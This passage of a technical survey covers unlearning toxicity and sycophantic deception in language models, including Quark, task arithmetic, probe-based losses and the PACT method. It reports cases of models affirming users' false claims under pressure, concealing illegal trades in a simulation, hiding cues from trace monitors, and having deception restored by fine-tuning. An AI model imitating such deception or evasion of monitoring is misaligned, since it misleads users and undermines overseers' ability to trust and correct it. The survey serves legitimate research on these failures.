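Toxic language is easier to target than agreement with mistaken users, because insults, slurs and threats are unwanted in nearly every context, with exceptions such as dialogue for an unpleasant character in a novel. The forget set can consist of toxic sentences with no conversation around them, and a tester can mostly judge the model's text without seeing the conversation it came from.

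### Measuring toxicity

The standard test gives the model a set of prompts and uses a classifier to score its continuations for toxicity. The best-known prompts come from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which took 100,000 sentences from web pages, with equal numbers from each quarter of a toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in two. The tester gives the model the first part, and the model writes the rest. One opening, "I cant believe the people of...", is harmless in itself but easy to finish with an insult.

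The usual classifier has been Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that gives each text a score between 0 and 1. Researchers generally count a score above 0.5 as toxic. Because a model's output varies by chance, they often draw 25 continuations for each prompt. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) describes two common measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, usually averaged over the prompts, and toxic fraction is the share of all continuations that count as toxic. A third measure, toxic probability, is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations is toxic. If each continuation has an independent chance $p$ of being toxic, this equals

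$$1-(1-p)^{25}.$$

With $p=0.03$ it is about 0.53, so a model can have an alarming toxic probability even though 97% of what it writes is harmless.

It is also uncertain what a single score means. *RealToxicityPrompts* treats it as a probability, but Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on data that was half toxic. On such data, a score of 0.8 would mean an 80% chance that a comment is toxic. Where only one comment in twenty is toxic, the same score would mean a chance of about 17%.

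Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without announcing every change. When researchers rescored the prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. A method could therefore seem to reduce toxicity merely because its outputs were scored with a later version of the classifier than the baseline's. The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to repeat the old measurements.

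A classifier's errors do more damage when developers also train on its scores. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, and a model trained to lower its toxicity score would learn to avoid such sentences. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) measured a similar side effect using perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for a model to predict. The model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high after strong detoxification.

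A model can also improve its score by writing less. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that a detoxified GPT-2 XL gave shorter replies to toxic prompts and sometimes wrote nothing.

### Quark

In 2022, Lu and colleagues used Perspective scores to train GPT-2 Large with their method, Quark. The model writes continuations for 85,000 training prompts. A program sorts these by score into five equal groups and labels each group with its own token. The model then trains on all five groups and learns what kind of text goes with each token. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from the original model's probabilities. In the next round, the model writes new samples after the token for the least toxic group, and the program adds them to the collection and sorts it again. After training, the operator always supplies the token for the least toxic group.

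On 10,000 new, non-toxic prompts, toxic probability fell from 0.520 to 0.035, and average maximum toxicity fell from 0.527 to 0.196. The text stayed fluent, with its perplexity under a larger GPT-2 model rising only from 11.3 to 12.5. Toxic probability also fell on story-writing prompts from another dataset, from 0.610 to 0.018.

Training on the least toxic group alone reduced toxic probability further, to 0.014 on a validation set, but perplexity rose to 21.9 and the text became much more repetitive. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to a narrow set of samples.

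Perspective supplied both the reward and the test scores, so some of the improvement could come from Quark learning to produce text whose toxicity the classifier underestimates. As a check, Lu and colleagues asked people to compare outputs in pairs. The raters found Quark's text less toxic in 21% of pairs and GPT-2's less toxic in 7%, and saw no difference in the rest. These ratings support the finding that Quark reduced toxicity, but they don't confirm the size of the reduction. Raters had no preference between Quark and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method trained on the same reward, although Quark scored slightly better on Perspective.

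Quark also trains the model to write toxic text after the tokens for the worst groups, so anyone who can supply one of those tokens may be able to bring the behaviour back. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the tokens' parameters before a public release, but the rest of the weights have learned from the toxic samples too. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) criticise such methods for teaching a model to generate harmful text and then suppressing it, which leaves openings for attackers who have the weights.

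### Subtracting a toxic model

Another early method, task arithmetic, needs toxic text but no reward. Liu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Biased Knowledge from Reasoning in Large Language Models via Machine Unlearning*, credit it to work by Ilharco and colleagues in 2022. Xie and colleagues later used the same idea to remove coding. Here the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on toxic text and subtracts a multiple of the change in each weight from the original model:

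$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_0-\lambda\,(\theta_{\text{toxic}}-\theta_0).$$

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the original model and 0.56 in the toxic copy. The change is 0.06, so the new weight is 0.44 if $\lambda=1$ and 0.47 if $\lambda=0.5$.

But fine-tuning on toxic text also teaches the model other things, perhaps including informal grammar or the usual length of an online comment. If those accounted for 0.04 of the change in this weight and toxicity for 0.02, subtracting the full change would remove three times as much as intended. A smaller $\lambda$ would do less damage but leave more of the toxicity.

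*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports this problem in Llama 2 7B, where plain subtraction could not effectively reduce toxicity without harming other abilities. The researchers compared the toxic change with the changes in seven other models fine-tuned on material such as physics books and Roman novels. They subtracted only the part specific to toxicity, which would give 0.48 in the example. This reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on tests of reasoning and general knowledge.

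Task arithmetic also takes some work to apply. *UniDetox* (2025) notes that the developer needs a toxic version of every model and has to tune the settings separately for each.

### An objective built for toxicity

Atil and colleagues designed a loss for reducing toxicity that uses probes on the model's activations. It lowered toxicity by 6–24%, compared with 2–3% for an RMU-like loss.

To train the probes, the researchers ran a frozen copy of each model on texts that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic, and recorded the activations at the last token. At each chosen layer, they fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. A high total indicates toxic text. The weights also define a direction, and the total measures how far the activations extend along it.

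Atil and colleagues measured how much the direction changes between layers in Llama 3.1 8B by computing the cosine similarity between the probes. Most pairs of layers scored below 0.5, an angle of more than 60 degrees. Neighbouring layers were more alike, and so were the late layers. The researchers conclude that the representation of toxicity rotates as text passes through the network, so no single direction works for all layers. But some of the difference could be noise, because two probes fitted to the same layer on different samples would also differ. Comparing such pairs would show how much of the difference between layers is due to noise.

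The forget loss is

$$L_F=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{toxic}}}\left[\sum_{i\in I}\big(M^i_{\text{updated}}(x)\cdot \mathbf{w}^i\big)^2\right].$$

Here $M^i_{\text{updated}}(x)$ is the list of activations at layer $i$ for the last token of a toxic text $x$, $\mathbf{w}^i$ is the probe's direction at that layer, and $I$ is the set of chosen layers. For example, if one layer had only two activations, 3 and 1, and the probe's direction were (0.6, 0.8), the product would be $3\times0.6+1\times0.8=2.6$ and the loss would be 6.76. Changing the activations to 1.44 and −1.08 would make both the product and the loss zero. Squaring the product makes −2.6 as bad as 2.6. Otherwise, training could keep lowering the loss by pushing the activations further in the opposite direction.

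The researchers used nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the network. Their forget set was the toxic half of ParaDetox, a collection that pairs toxic sentences with inoffensive versions, and their retain set was Wikipedia text. They tested the models on an especially difficult subset of the RealToxicityPrompts collection. The combined score in the table below is

$$S=(1-T)\times\frac{A-0.25}{0.75},$$

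where $T$ is toxicity and $A$ is accuracy on MMLU. The score is zero if the model does no better than guessing on MMLU, however polite it is.

| Model | Original | RMU | Adaptive RMU | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

Adaptive RMU adjusts the size of RMU's push to suit the activations. It has the best score in every row, but only the gain on Llama is large. For a model with 60% accuracy on MMLU, a gain of 0.02 is equivalent to toxicity falling by about four percentage points with no loss of accuracy. Atil and colleagues name Mistral as one of the two models that improved most, yet its combined score barely rose, so it probably lost some general ability. The scores have no margins of error, and the smaller gains could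 be partly chance.

It is also uncertain whether the loss works as intended. The toxicity signal seemed strongest in the late layers. In Olmo, the loss rose sharply in these layers during training, and in Qwen it passed 80 in some of them. Training had not removed the directions there, but both models became somewhat less toxic.

### Does toxicity need its own objective?

Atil and colleagues argue that different targets need different objectives. Their results show that a method designed for hazardous knowledge can't be relied on to reduce toxicity. To support the wider claim, they would also need to test the toxicity objective on hazardous knowledge, which they don't report doing. If probes for dangerous biology at nine layers also beat RMU on WMDP, the new objective might be better for both targets.

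The comparison also changes several things at once. RMU pushes activations at one layer towards a random vector, while the new loss acts on nine layers and uses directions learned from human labels. When the researchers varied the number of layers in Llama, the new loss had little effect with one or two layers and usually worked better with three or more. Much of its advantage could therefore come from the number of layers, and applying RMU to nine layers would test this. The choice of layers mattered nearly as much as the number, and middle and late layers were especially useful.

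There is also some evidence against the wider claim. Pochinkov and Schoots reduced both coding and toxicity with the same pruning method, and Xie and colleagues used subtraction for both. Neither result shows that one objective is best for every target, but unlearning a behaviour doesn't always require a special objective.

The measurement depends on one classifier, trained on the TRuST dataset. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, report that it agreed with the human labels on 79% of test texts. Perspective agreed on only 50%, but it defines toxicity differently. The annotators often disagreed with each other, with an agreement score of 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

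Random classifier errors would make an improvement look smaller than it is. The classifier caught about 79% of the toxic test texts and wrongly flagged about 21% of the non-toxic ones. At those rates, a true fall of ten percentage points would be measured as about six.

Systematic errors are more worrying, because the probes were trained on TRuST labels too. If the annotators were too quick to label texts containing certain words as toxic, training would discourage those words and the classifier would score their absence as an improvement. RMU does not use the labels, so it would not gain this advantage. Human ratings of the outputs, like those for Quark, would be a useful check.

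The results are a poor guide to much larger models because they vary widely even among the four tested, which all have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The paper includes no relearning test, so it is unclear whether the method removes toxicity or suppresses it. The new loss is meant to weaken the toxic patterns that DPO leaves in place, but training could reduce this loss by encoding toxicity in directions that the probes don't cover.

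### Recognising toxic language without writing it

A model needs to recognise abuse to help moderators and understand it to reply to abusive messages. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) therefore argues that detoxification should stop toxic output without erasing knowledge of toxic language. The researchers steered the activations of Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity as it wrote, then asked it about the history of swear words and why racial slurs are harmful. They read the answers without scoring them and judged that the model had kept this knowledge, though the steering garbled some of the offensive words.

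The loss designed by Atil and colleagues could plausibly damage the model's ability to recognize toxic text, since it acts on the same signal that lets a probe identify such text. MMLU would probably not reveal the damage. A brief search found no unlearning study that scores both recognition and production.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), filtering toxic text out of the training data made models less likely to write such text but also worse at identifying it. A model trained without any toxic text would presumably have the same weakness. Under the data-deletion definition, then, an unlearned model should become worse at recognising toxicity. If the aim is only to change the model's disposition, this is an unwanted side effect.

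Wang and colleagues tried to train a model to understand toxic language without generating it. They continued pretraining OLMo 1B, a small open model, on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of which came from Reddit documents that a toxicity filter had rejected. In one version, the toxic passages stayed in the model's input, but the loss excluded the model's predictions of them. The model got no direct training in writing these passages, but it was still trained to use them to predict the harmless text that followed. Another version trained the model to assign a lower probability to the most toxic passages.

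The researchers measured production by scoring continuations of 2,000 prompts with Perspective, and recognition by training probes on the models' activations to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. Both versions recognised toxicity better than a model trained normally on the same documents, and wrote much less of it. The original model, which had seen little toxic text, wrote the least but was the worst at recognising it. So the two abilities can be separated, at least in a small model that learns about toxicity this way from the start. It is not yet known whether unlearning can separate them afterwards.

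A model's ability to recognize toxic language may also make its toxic output easier to control. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the same small model on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. With more 4chan text, the models became more toxic but also better at detecting toxicity. When the researchers steered the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity, models trained on up to a certain amount of 4chan text became less toxic than those trained on none. They argue that a model trained on more toxic examples represents toxicity more separately from other concepts, so steering can target it with fewer side effects. But anyone who runs the weights without steering gets a more toxic model than if the 4chan text had been filtered out of the training data.

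## Unlearning deception without losing the use of context

Agreement with mistaken users is a conditional behaviour. Unlike toxic language, it appears only in some contexts and is unwanted only there. Tang and Khanna treat it as a form of deception, which they define as asserting something the model does not hold true. To find out what a model holds true, they ask it a question without pressure to please the user. If it answers correctly, but affirms a false answer when instructed to please the user, the target for unlearning is the link between the pressure and the false answer.

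### A forget set of contrasts

Tang and Khanna used two open models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ and a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1. Both are reasoning models, which write out a reasoning trace before the answer that the user sees. Each entry in the forget set has five parts:

$$(x,\;c^+,\;c^-,\;y^D,\;y^H).$$

Here $x$ is a question, $c^+$ is a context that pressures the model, and $c^-$ is a neutral context. The model's deceptive answer under pressure is $y^D$, and its honest answer in the neutral context is $y^H$. The model generates both answers itself.

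One question asks which Australian town, now a city, Japan bombed in February 1942. In the pressured version, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) makes agreeing with the user the model's most important objective, and the user suggests Sydney. R1 told the user that Sydney was "absolutely correct" and cited a submarine attack on Sydney Harbour, which did not happen until May. When given the question alone, R1 correctly answered Darwin.

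This entry passes the filter because the neutral answer is correct and the pressured answer asserts the user's false claim. The filter would have rejected the entry if R1 had said Sydney both times, because that would have been a mistake rather than deception, or if it had said Darwin both times, because there would have been no deception to unlearn. R1's reasoning under pressure never mentioned Darwin, so a filter that searched the reasoning for the correct answer would have missed this case.

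Other entries come from MASK, a benchmark that gives a model a persona with a reason to lie. In one, the model speaks for the drug company Purdue Pharma, and a journalist asks whether the company misled doctors about OxyContin. The neutral version replaces the persona prompt with an instruction to answer truthfully. This works badly when the persona prompt also contains the facts, as in about a quarter of the MASK entries. In one of these, the "honest" answer was about a different person with the same name.

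The filter admitted 17.6% of 7,268 candidate sycophancy prompts for R1 and 36.5% for QwQ. It is a noisy test of what a model holds true. When Tang and Khanna asked the original models the held-out questions again without pressure, R1 answered correctly most of the time on only 46.7% of the questions, compared with 70.3% for QwQ. They therefore do not count a false answer as deceptive if the model mostly gives the same answer in the neutral context.

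*RepSelect* (2026) describes a simpler contrast for unlearning sycophancy. Its forget set pairs 250 prompts with flattering replies, and its retain set pairs the same prompts with impartial replies. This protects the model's ability to answer those prompts, but because the context is the same in both sets, the examples don't show when agreement would be appropriate.

### Lowering one answer or copying another

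To measure deception, Tang and Khanna asked each held-out question three times under pressure. A program flagged the question if any visible answer asserted the false claim, and Claude, a language model, then judged whether the flagged answers were deceptive. The deception rates below include this correction unless stated otherwise. Nobody compared Claude's judgments with those of human raters. Claude also found deception in 25 of 60 unflagged questions from the original models, so the starting rates are probably too low.

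NPO, which only lowers the probability of the deceptive answer, cut deception from 50.4% to 25.0% on R1. On QwQ the rate fell from 66.6% to 2.5%, but the model often kept the flattery and dropped only the false claim, telling one user that their intuition was "so close" to the truth. It answered only 22.4% of the questions correctly under pressure, compared with 72.7% in the neutral context.

The alternative is to train the model to give its own neutral answer under pressure:

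$$\ell_{\text{CD}}=-\mathbb{E}\,\log \pi_\theta\big(y^H,t^H\,\big|\,x,c^+\big).$$

Here $t^H$ is the trace that led to the honest answer, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained. The loss is lowest when the model responds to the pressured prompt exactly as the original model responded to the neutral one. Tang and Khanna call this counterfactual distillation.

It is close to an existing remedy for sycophancy. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) introduced a method that trains a model to reason the same way with and without a misleading cue. Training on one kind of cue also reduced the effect of eight others. The method doesn't need correct answers, but it needs a version of the prompt without the cue. No such version exists for a bias towards options in a certain position, for example, because the options always have some order. *Consistency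 Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) tests a variant that matches the model's activations instead of its output.

An older remedy uses synthetic data. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, found that models would agree with false sums if the user did, even when they could recognise the sums as false. Fine-tuning the models on public language tasks to answer regardless of the user's opinion reduced sycophancy. Tang and Khanna tried a version of this, training on reference answers with no reasoning trace. It removed most of the deception, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from about 94% to 37% on QwQ and 76% on R1, because the models learned to skip their reasoning. The original method was not designed for reasoning models, so this result shows a risk of adapting it but is not a fair test of it.

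Training a model on its own answers can still damage its abilities. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on a fixed set of these answers lowered a mathematics score by 28 points in one case. In the paper's method, the model instead writes a fresh answer to the pressured prompt at each training step, and a frozen copy that sees only the clean prompt scores every token. Across three models, this lowered the sycophancy rate from 15.4% to 8.1% and mostly avoided the loss of ability. Training on fixed answers lowered the rate to 11.2%.

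Consistency training helps only if the answer the model learns to copy is a good one. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that several consistency training methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but increased sycophancy, possibly because sycophancy was already a consistent habit that the training reinforced. Tang and Khanna's filter guards against this by accepting only neutral answers that are correct.

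### Context blindness

Counterfactual distillation cut deception to 2.5% on R1 and 0.7% on QwQ. Scores on school mathematics and MMLU either rose or fell by less than a point. But the models also became much worse at using their system prompts.

Tang and Khanna gave each model 30 prompts with a secret to keep from the user, such as a surprise party. Before training, R1 kept 28 secrets and QwQ kept 27. After training, each kept 2. In most failures, the model dropped its role as a friend who knew the secret, answered like an outside assistant, and listed the secret among the possibilities. QwQ's adherence to formatting instructions in the system prompt fell from 94.2% to 74.8%, and R1's fell from 82.4% to 54.8%. QwQ had always obeyed an instruction never to use commas, but after training it did so only 20% of the time.

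Tang and Khanna call this context blindness. The model wrote its neutral answer without seeing the pressured context, so neither the answer nor the trace refers to it. Training the model to copy them teaches it to respond as if the context were absent, and it starts to ignore harmless instructions in the same place too. The mathematics questions and MMLU include no system prompt, so they could not reveal the problem.

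The severity of the loss depends on the training examples. In the main run, 90 of QwQ's 500 examples came from MASK. In a control run with only 7, QwQ kept 20 secrets instead of 2, and its adherence was 89.4%. R1 improved less, keeping 5 secrets. The MASK examples train a model to abandon a role that the system prompt gives it, and the models that gave away secrets often abandoned their roles too. These examples may therefore have caused much of QwQ's loss, though they explain less of R1's.

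In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that after standard consistency training, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B were less likely to mention a misleading cue even when it still changed their answers. This makes reasoning traces less useful to developers who read them for signs of trouble.

Their remedy leaves the wording free and rewards only how often the model follows the cue. Each reply to the prompt with the cue gets the reward

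$$r=-(p_x-p_{\text{ref}})(T-p_x),$$

where $p_x$ is the share of replies that follow the cue, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the share that give the same answer without it. $T$ is 1 if this reply follows the cue and 0 if it does not. With rates of 40% and 5%, a reply that follows the cue gets $-0.35\times0.6=-0.21$, and one that doesn't gets $+0.14$. On kinds of cue that were not in the training data, this reduced sycophancy at least as much as standard consistency training, and the models did not mention the cues significantly less often. It needed far fewer prompts but more compute, because the model wrote 128 replies to each version of every prompt.

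### Registering the pressure

Tang and Khanna's own remedy is pressure-aware counterfactual training, or PACT. It keeps the honest answer and trace but puts a short acknowledgement $a(c^+)$ before the trace:

$$\ell_{\text{aware}}=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\pi_\theta\big(y^H,\;a(c^+)\oplus t^H\,\big|\,x,c^+\big),$$

where $\oplus$ joins the two pieces of text. The acknowledgement notes that the system prompt calls for agreement and that the user has suggested a certain answer, then states that the model will work the question out on its merits. It comes from a handful of templates, so nobody has to write new text for each example.

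The other term is a retain loss on harmless uses of the system prompt:

$$\ell_{\text{ret}}=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\pi_\theta(r\,|\,s,u),\qquad L_{\text{PACT}}=\ell_{\text{aware}}+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{ret}}.$$

Here $s$ is a system prompt, $u$ is the user's message and $r$ is the original model's reply. The weight $\lambda$ was 1. The retain set started from 390 prompts with formatting rules, personas and secrets. None of these prompts came from the tests.

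The table gives the result for R1 and then QwQ in each cell. The last column covers users who suggested the right answer.

| Method | Deception | Secrets kept, of 30 | Follows system prompt | Trace mentions user | Agrees with correct user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.4% / 66.6% | 28 / 27 | 82.4% / 94.2% | 91% / 99.8% | 88.9% / 91.5% |
| NPO | 25.0% / 2.5% | 25 / 18 | 82.6% / 96.6% | 76% / 99.9% | 69.4% / 72.2% |
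| Copying the neutral answer | 2.5% / 0.7% | 2 / 2 | 54.8% / 74.8% | 14% / 34% | 50.0% / 76.3% |
| Acknowledgement only | 4.2% / 0.7% | 6 / 9 | 48.0% / 84.2% | 99.4% / 99.9% | 54.6% / 77.4% |
| Copying plus retain set | 4.2% / 0.0% | 24 / 26 | 82.8% / 94.4% | 15% / 40% | 60.2% / 75.2% |
| PACT | 2.5% / 1.0% | 25 / 28 | 81.4% / 93.6% | 97.8% / 99.4% | 52.8% / 77.0% |

PACT removed about as much deception as copying and kept the models' use of the system prompt close to its original level. Each row comes from a single training run per model, so the small differences between the last three rows may be due to chance. Tang and Khanna did repeat the copying method with another random seed and another order of examples, and deception stayed between 0.7% and 5.8%.

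The retain set restores secret-keeping and adherence, and the acknowledgement term restores mentions of the user in the trace. Tang and Khanna combine removal and retention in a score from 0 to 1. PACT reaches 0.86 on R1 and 0.94 on QwQ, and no method outside the PACT variants scored above 0.60 on R1 or 0.77 on QwQ.

This score favours PACT in one respect, because it includes the share of traces that contain the word "user", which appears in the published example of an acknowledgement. Without this measure, PACT would score 0.86 on R1 and 0.94 on QwQ, while copying plus the retain set would score at most 0.90 and 0.99, depending on its results on the mathematics test and MMLU, which it did not take. The acknowledgement is therefore worth adding mainly if it helps people monitor the model, but Tang and Khanna have not tested whether a monitor can detect pressure from these traces as well as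 from the original model's.

Tang and Khanna also tried generating the honest answers under pressure, with an added instruction to be honest. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) similarly proposes training a model on its own answers to an honesty prompt, concentrating on cases where it gives in to pressure. In Tang and Khanna's version, the models kept most of their secrets, but deception fell only to 17.6% on R1 and 4.4% on QwQ. An example could be used only if the instructed model answered correctly, which limited the usable examples to 153 out of 700 for R1 and 239 for QwQ.

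### Users who are right

PACT also made the models agree less often with users who were right. On R1, agreement fell from 88.9% to 52.8%. The combined score leaves this out, and including it would lower PACT's result on R1 from 0.86 to about 0.80.

Most of the change was on questions that the model could not answer correctly by itself. On these, agreement with a correct user fell from 81% to 25% for R1 and from 82% to 30% for QwQ. Tang and Khanna regard this as a change of policy rather than a loss of context, because the model cannot tell a correct suggestion from a false one. Before training, R1 also accepted false suggestions on 45% of such questions and QwQ on 58%, and PACT cut these rates to 2% and 4%. That is a reasonable defence, but the new policy would still harm users who know more than the model. R1's agreement also fell from 96% to 77% on questions that it could answer, which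 lack of knowledge does not explain well.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) gives reason to expect that unlearning deception could weaken a model's use of context. It argues that sycophancy is an excess of a useful behaviour, revising an answer in response to new information. In its tests, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from an apparently reliable source, the figures were 27% and 98%. For half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, so some of Opus 5's apparent independence was a failure to accept good corrections.

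They then looked for a shared mechanism in two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In each model, they zeroed out 1,000 weights that seemed to support sycophancy, which they had chosen without using any examples of reliable sources. The models became less sycophantic but also less responsive to reliable sources, even when a source would have corrected a mistake. Their general abilities stayed almost the same, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed this loss either.

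This account also casts some doubt on the word "deception". If a user's claim counts as weak evidence, a model that changes its answer may have revised its estimate, in which case its answer to a neutral prompt no longer reflects that estimate. Shapira and colleagues found that models gave in to users about as often when told that only a private grader would see the answer, which is hard to explain as an attempt to please. "Deception" better describes the instructed cases in Tang and Khanna's study. In their pilot study of R1, about 59% of the sycophantic traces contained a stated intent to deceive when the system prompt demanded agreement, but none did without that instruction.

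Developers could train for both goals at once. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) use separate rewards for resisting social pressure and for responding to evidence in the prompt, because a single reward can fail to distinguish stubbornness from good judgment. They report less sycophancy on all their measures in five models. On a separate benchmark, one kind of sycophancy that the training had not covered fell by up to 17 points.

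### Remedies without further training

An operator could tell the model not to affirm false claims. When Tang and Khanna added such an instruction, deception fell to 18.3% on R1 and 7.6% on QwQ, still well above PACT's rates. *SWAY* (2026) reports that telling a model not to be sycophantic sometimes made it more sycophantic, while a prompt that led it through counterfactual reasoning nearly eliminated sycophancy in most cases.

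Another option is to steer the model's activations while it writes. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the best of three steering methods raised Llama 3.3 70B's share of honest answers on MASK from 53.6% to 81.2%. Like a gate, steering works only while the operator keeps it running.

*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) describes a way to permanently edit a model's weights without training. In Llama 3.1 8B, the edit cut the rate of false claims under instructions to lie from 68.4% to 8.3%. The best steering method reduced it to 32.4%, and an honesty prompt to 55.7%. Removing weights chosen using falsehoods in fiction, instead of instructions to lie, reduced lying even more on average across five models. Lying and fiction may therefore depend on some of the same weights, in which case such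 an edit should also be tested on storytelling and role-play.

### Other wordings and other kinds of pressure

Nearly all the main test questions used the system prompt from training, so a model could have done well by learning to disobey that one instruction. Tang and Khanna checked for this, but they ran the transfer tests on the copying method rather than PACT.

Without the system prompt, the only pressure on the model was the user's mistaken belief. Deception was much rarer here even before copying, which reduced it from 16.9% to 3.9% on R1 and from 8.8% to zero on QwQ. Three other tests reworded the system prompt, and a fourth put a request for agreement in the user's own message. Across these four tests, the share of flagged answers fell from 23–75% to 3–10%. When the user pushed for three turns, first asking whether the model was certain and then claiming that others agreed, copying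 reduced deception from 53.8% to 10.2% on R1 and from 76.6% to 3.0% on QwQ.

Transfer to other kinds of deception was weaker. On new MASK questions, where a persona has a reason to misstate facts, lying fell by about half, from 34.5% to 17.5% on R1 and from 44.1% to 20.9% on QwQ. Few of the training examples were of this kind. Training QwQ on 90 MASK examples alone cut its deception in the main test, which was mostly sycophancy, from 66.6% to 7.4%, while training it on 90 sycophancy examples cut it to 0.3%.

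The hardest test was a simulation in which the model manages investments and can trade illegally on inside information. Models trained on the MASK examples with versions of the copying method made fewer illegal trades, but no version made a model less likely to conceal a trade once it had made one. Concealment is the deceptive part, so the drop in illegal trades is poor evidence that the models had become more honest in general.

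PACT trains a model towards the same answers as copying does, so its results may be similar. However, its acknowledgements describe specific kinds of pressure, and it is hard to predict what a model will write under other kinds.

### Relearning and the cost of hardening

Anyone with the weights can try to train the deception back in. Tang and Khanna fine-tuned the unlearned models on ten deceptive answers, either from the forget set or to questions that no method had used in training. The table shows the share of held-out questions that the program flagged. The judge confirmed most of the flags it checked.

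| Model and method | Before | Ten forget-set examples | Ten new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, copying | 4.9% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| R1, PACT | 6.8% | 78.6% | 77.7% |
| QwQ, copying | 1.1% | 65.2% | 78.8% |
| QwQ, PACT | 2.9% | 59.3% | 71.8% |

The original models' rates on these questions were 63.1% for R1 and 71.1% for QwQ, so ten examples restored most of the deception and sometimes raised it above its original level. After 100 steps of harmless fine-tuning on honest answers to neutral questions, the flag rate for the copying method was still only 5.8% on R1 and 2.2% on QwQ.

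The study did not include a model that had never been deceptive, so the nearest comparison is each original model on questions it had answered honestly. Fine-tuning on the same ten forget-set examples made R1 deceptive on 31% of these questions and QwQ on 44%, well below the rates in the table. This points to suppression, but the comparison is imperfect. The original models may have been honest on these questions because they are unusually hard to mislead on them, and they were already deceptive on other questions.

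The activations also point to suppression. After copying, a simple classifier could still tell pressured prompts from neutral ones with 93–99% accuracy, so the "blind" models still encoded the context. In a late layer, training had pushed the activations for pressured prompts the opposite way along the direction that separates the two contexts. In QwQ, their average position moved from +176 to −171. A few fine-tuning steps could cancel such a late correction, which leaves the earlier processing in place.

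Tang and Khanna tried to harden the copying method by simulating the attack during unlearning. At each step, the program fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on a deceptive answer $K=16$ times, which gives the weights $\theta_K$. It then adds the loss

$$\ell_{\text{tr}}=-\log\pi_{\theta_K}(y^H|x,c^+)-\log\pi_{\theta_K}(y^H|x,c^-),$$

with traces omitted here for brevity. This loss is low if the model still gives the honest answer after the simulated attack. It makes each training step take about ten times as much compute.

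The hardened models resisted an attack that used ten forget-set examples, with flag rates of 10.7% on R1 and 4.0% on QwQ. With 25 examples, the rates rose to 24.3% and 85.7%. Tripling the learning rate with ten examples raised them to 49.5% and 72.9%. The protection therefore works only against attacks fairly similar to the simulated one.

Hardening also made the models worse at using context. Adherence to the system prompt was lower after hardening than after copying on the same examples, at 45.0% versus 64.2% for R1 and 70.6% versus 89.4% for QwQ, and traces mentioned the user much less often. QwQ kept 2 secrets after hardening compared with 20 after copying, although R1 kept 12 compared with 5. Tang and Khanna have not yet combined hardening with PACT, so it is unknown whether the retain set would prevent these losses.

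## Whether behavioural unlearning carries over to new prompts, tasks and languages

The models that Tang and Khanna trained on honest answers mostly stayed honest when the same pressure was worded differently, but they were no less likely to conceal an illegal trade once they had made one. Whether unlearning carries over depends on how the new situation differs from the training examples. If a developer trains a model to stop explaining how to burgle a house, a new request could differ from the forget set in at least five ways.

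| What changes | Example | A fair test |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The user rephrases the question or disguises it | New wordings that the original model answered |
| Topic | The user asks how to steal a car | Subjects absent from the forget set |
| Output format | The user wants a persuasive article about burglary | The same content in several formats |
| Language | The user asks in Hindi | Checked translations, in languages that the model writes well |
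| Conversation to action | The model controls a browser and has to order a stolen key | Tasks in a practice system, scored by what happened there |

In this section, language is only the medium, whereas in the seven-language experiment it was the skill to remove. A stricter version of the same test, such as MBPP+ for MBPP, does not show whether unlearning carries over to new prompts, tasks or languages.

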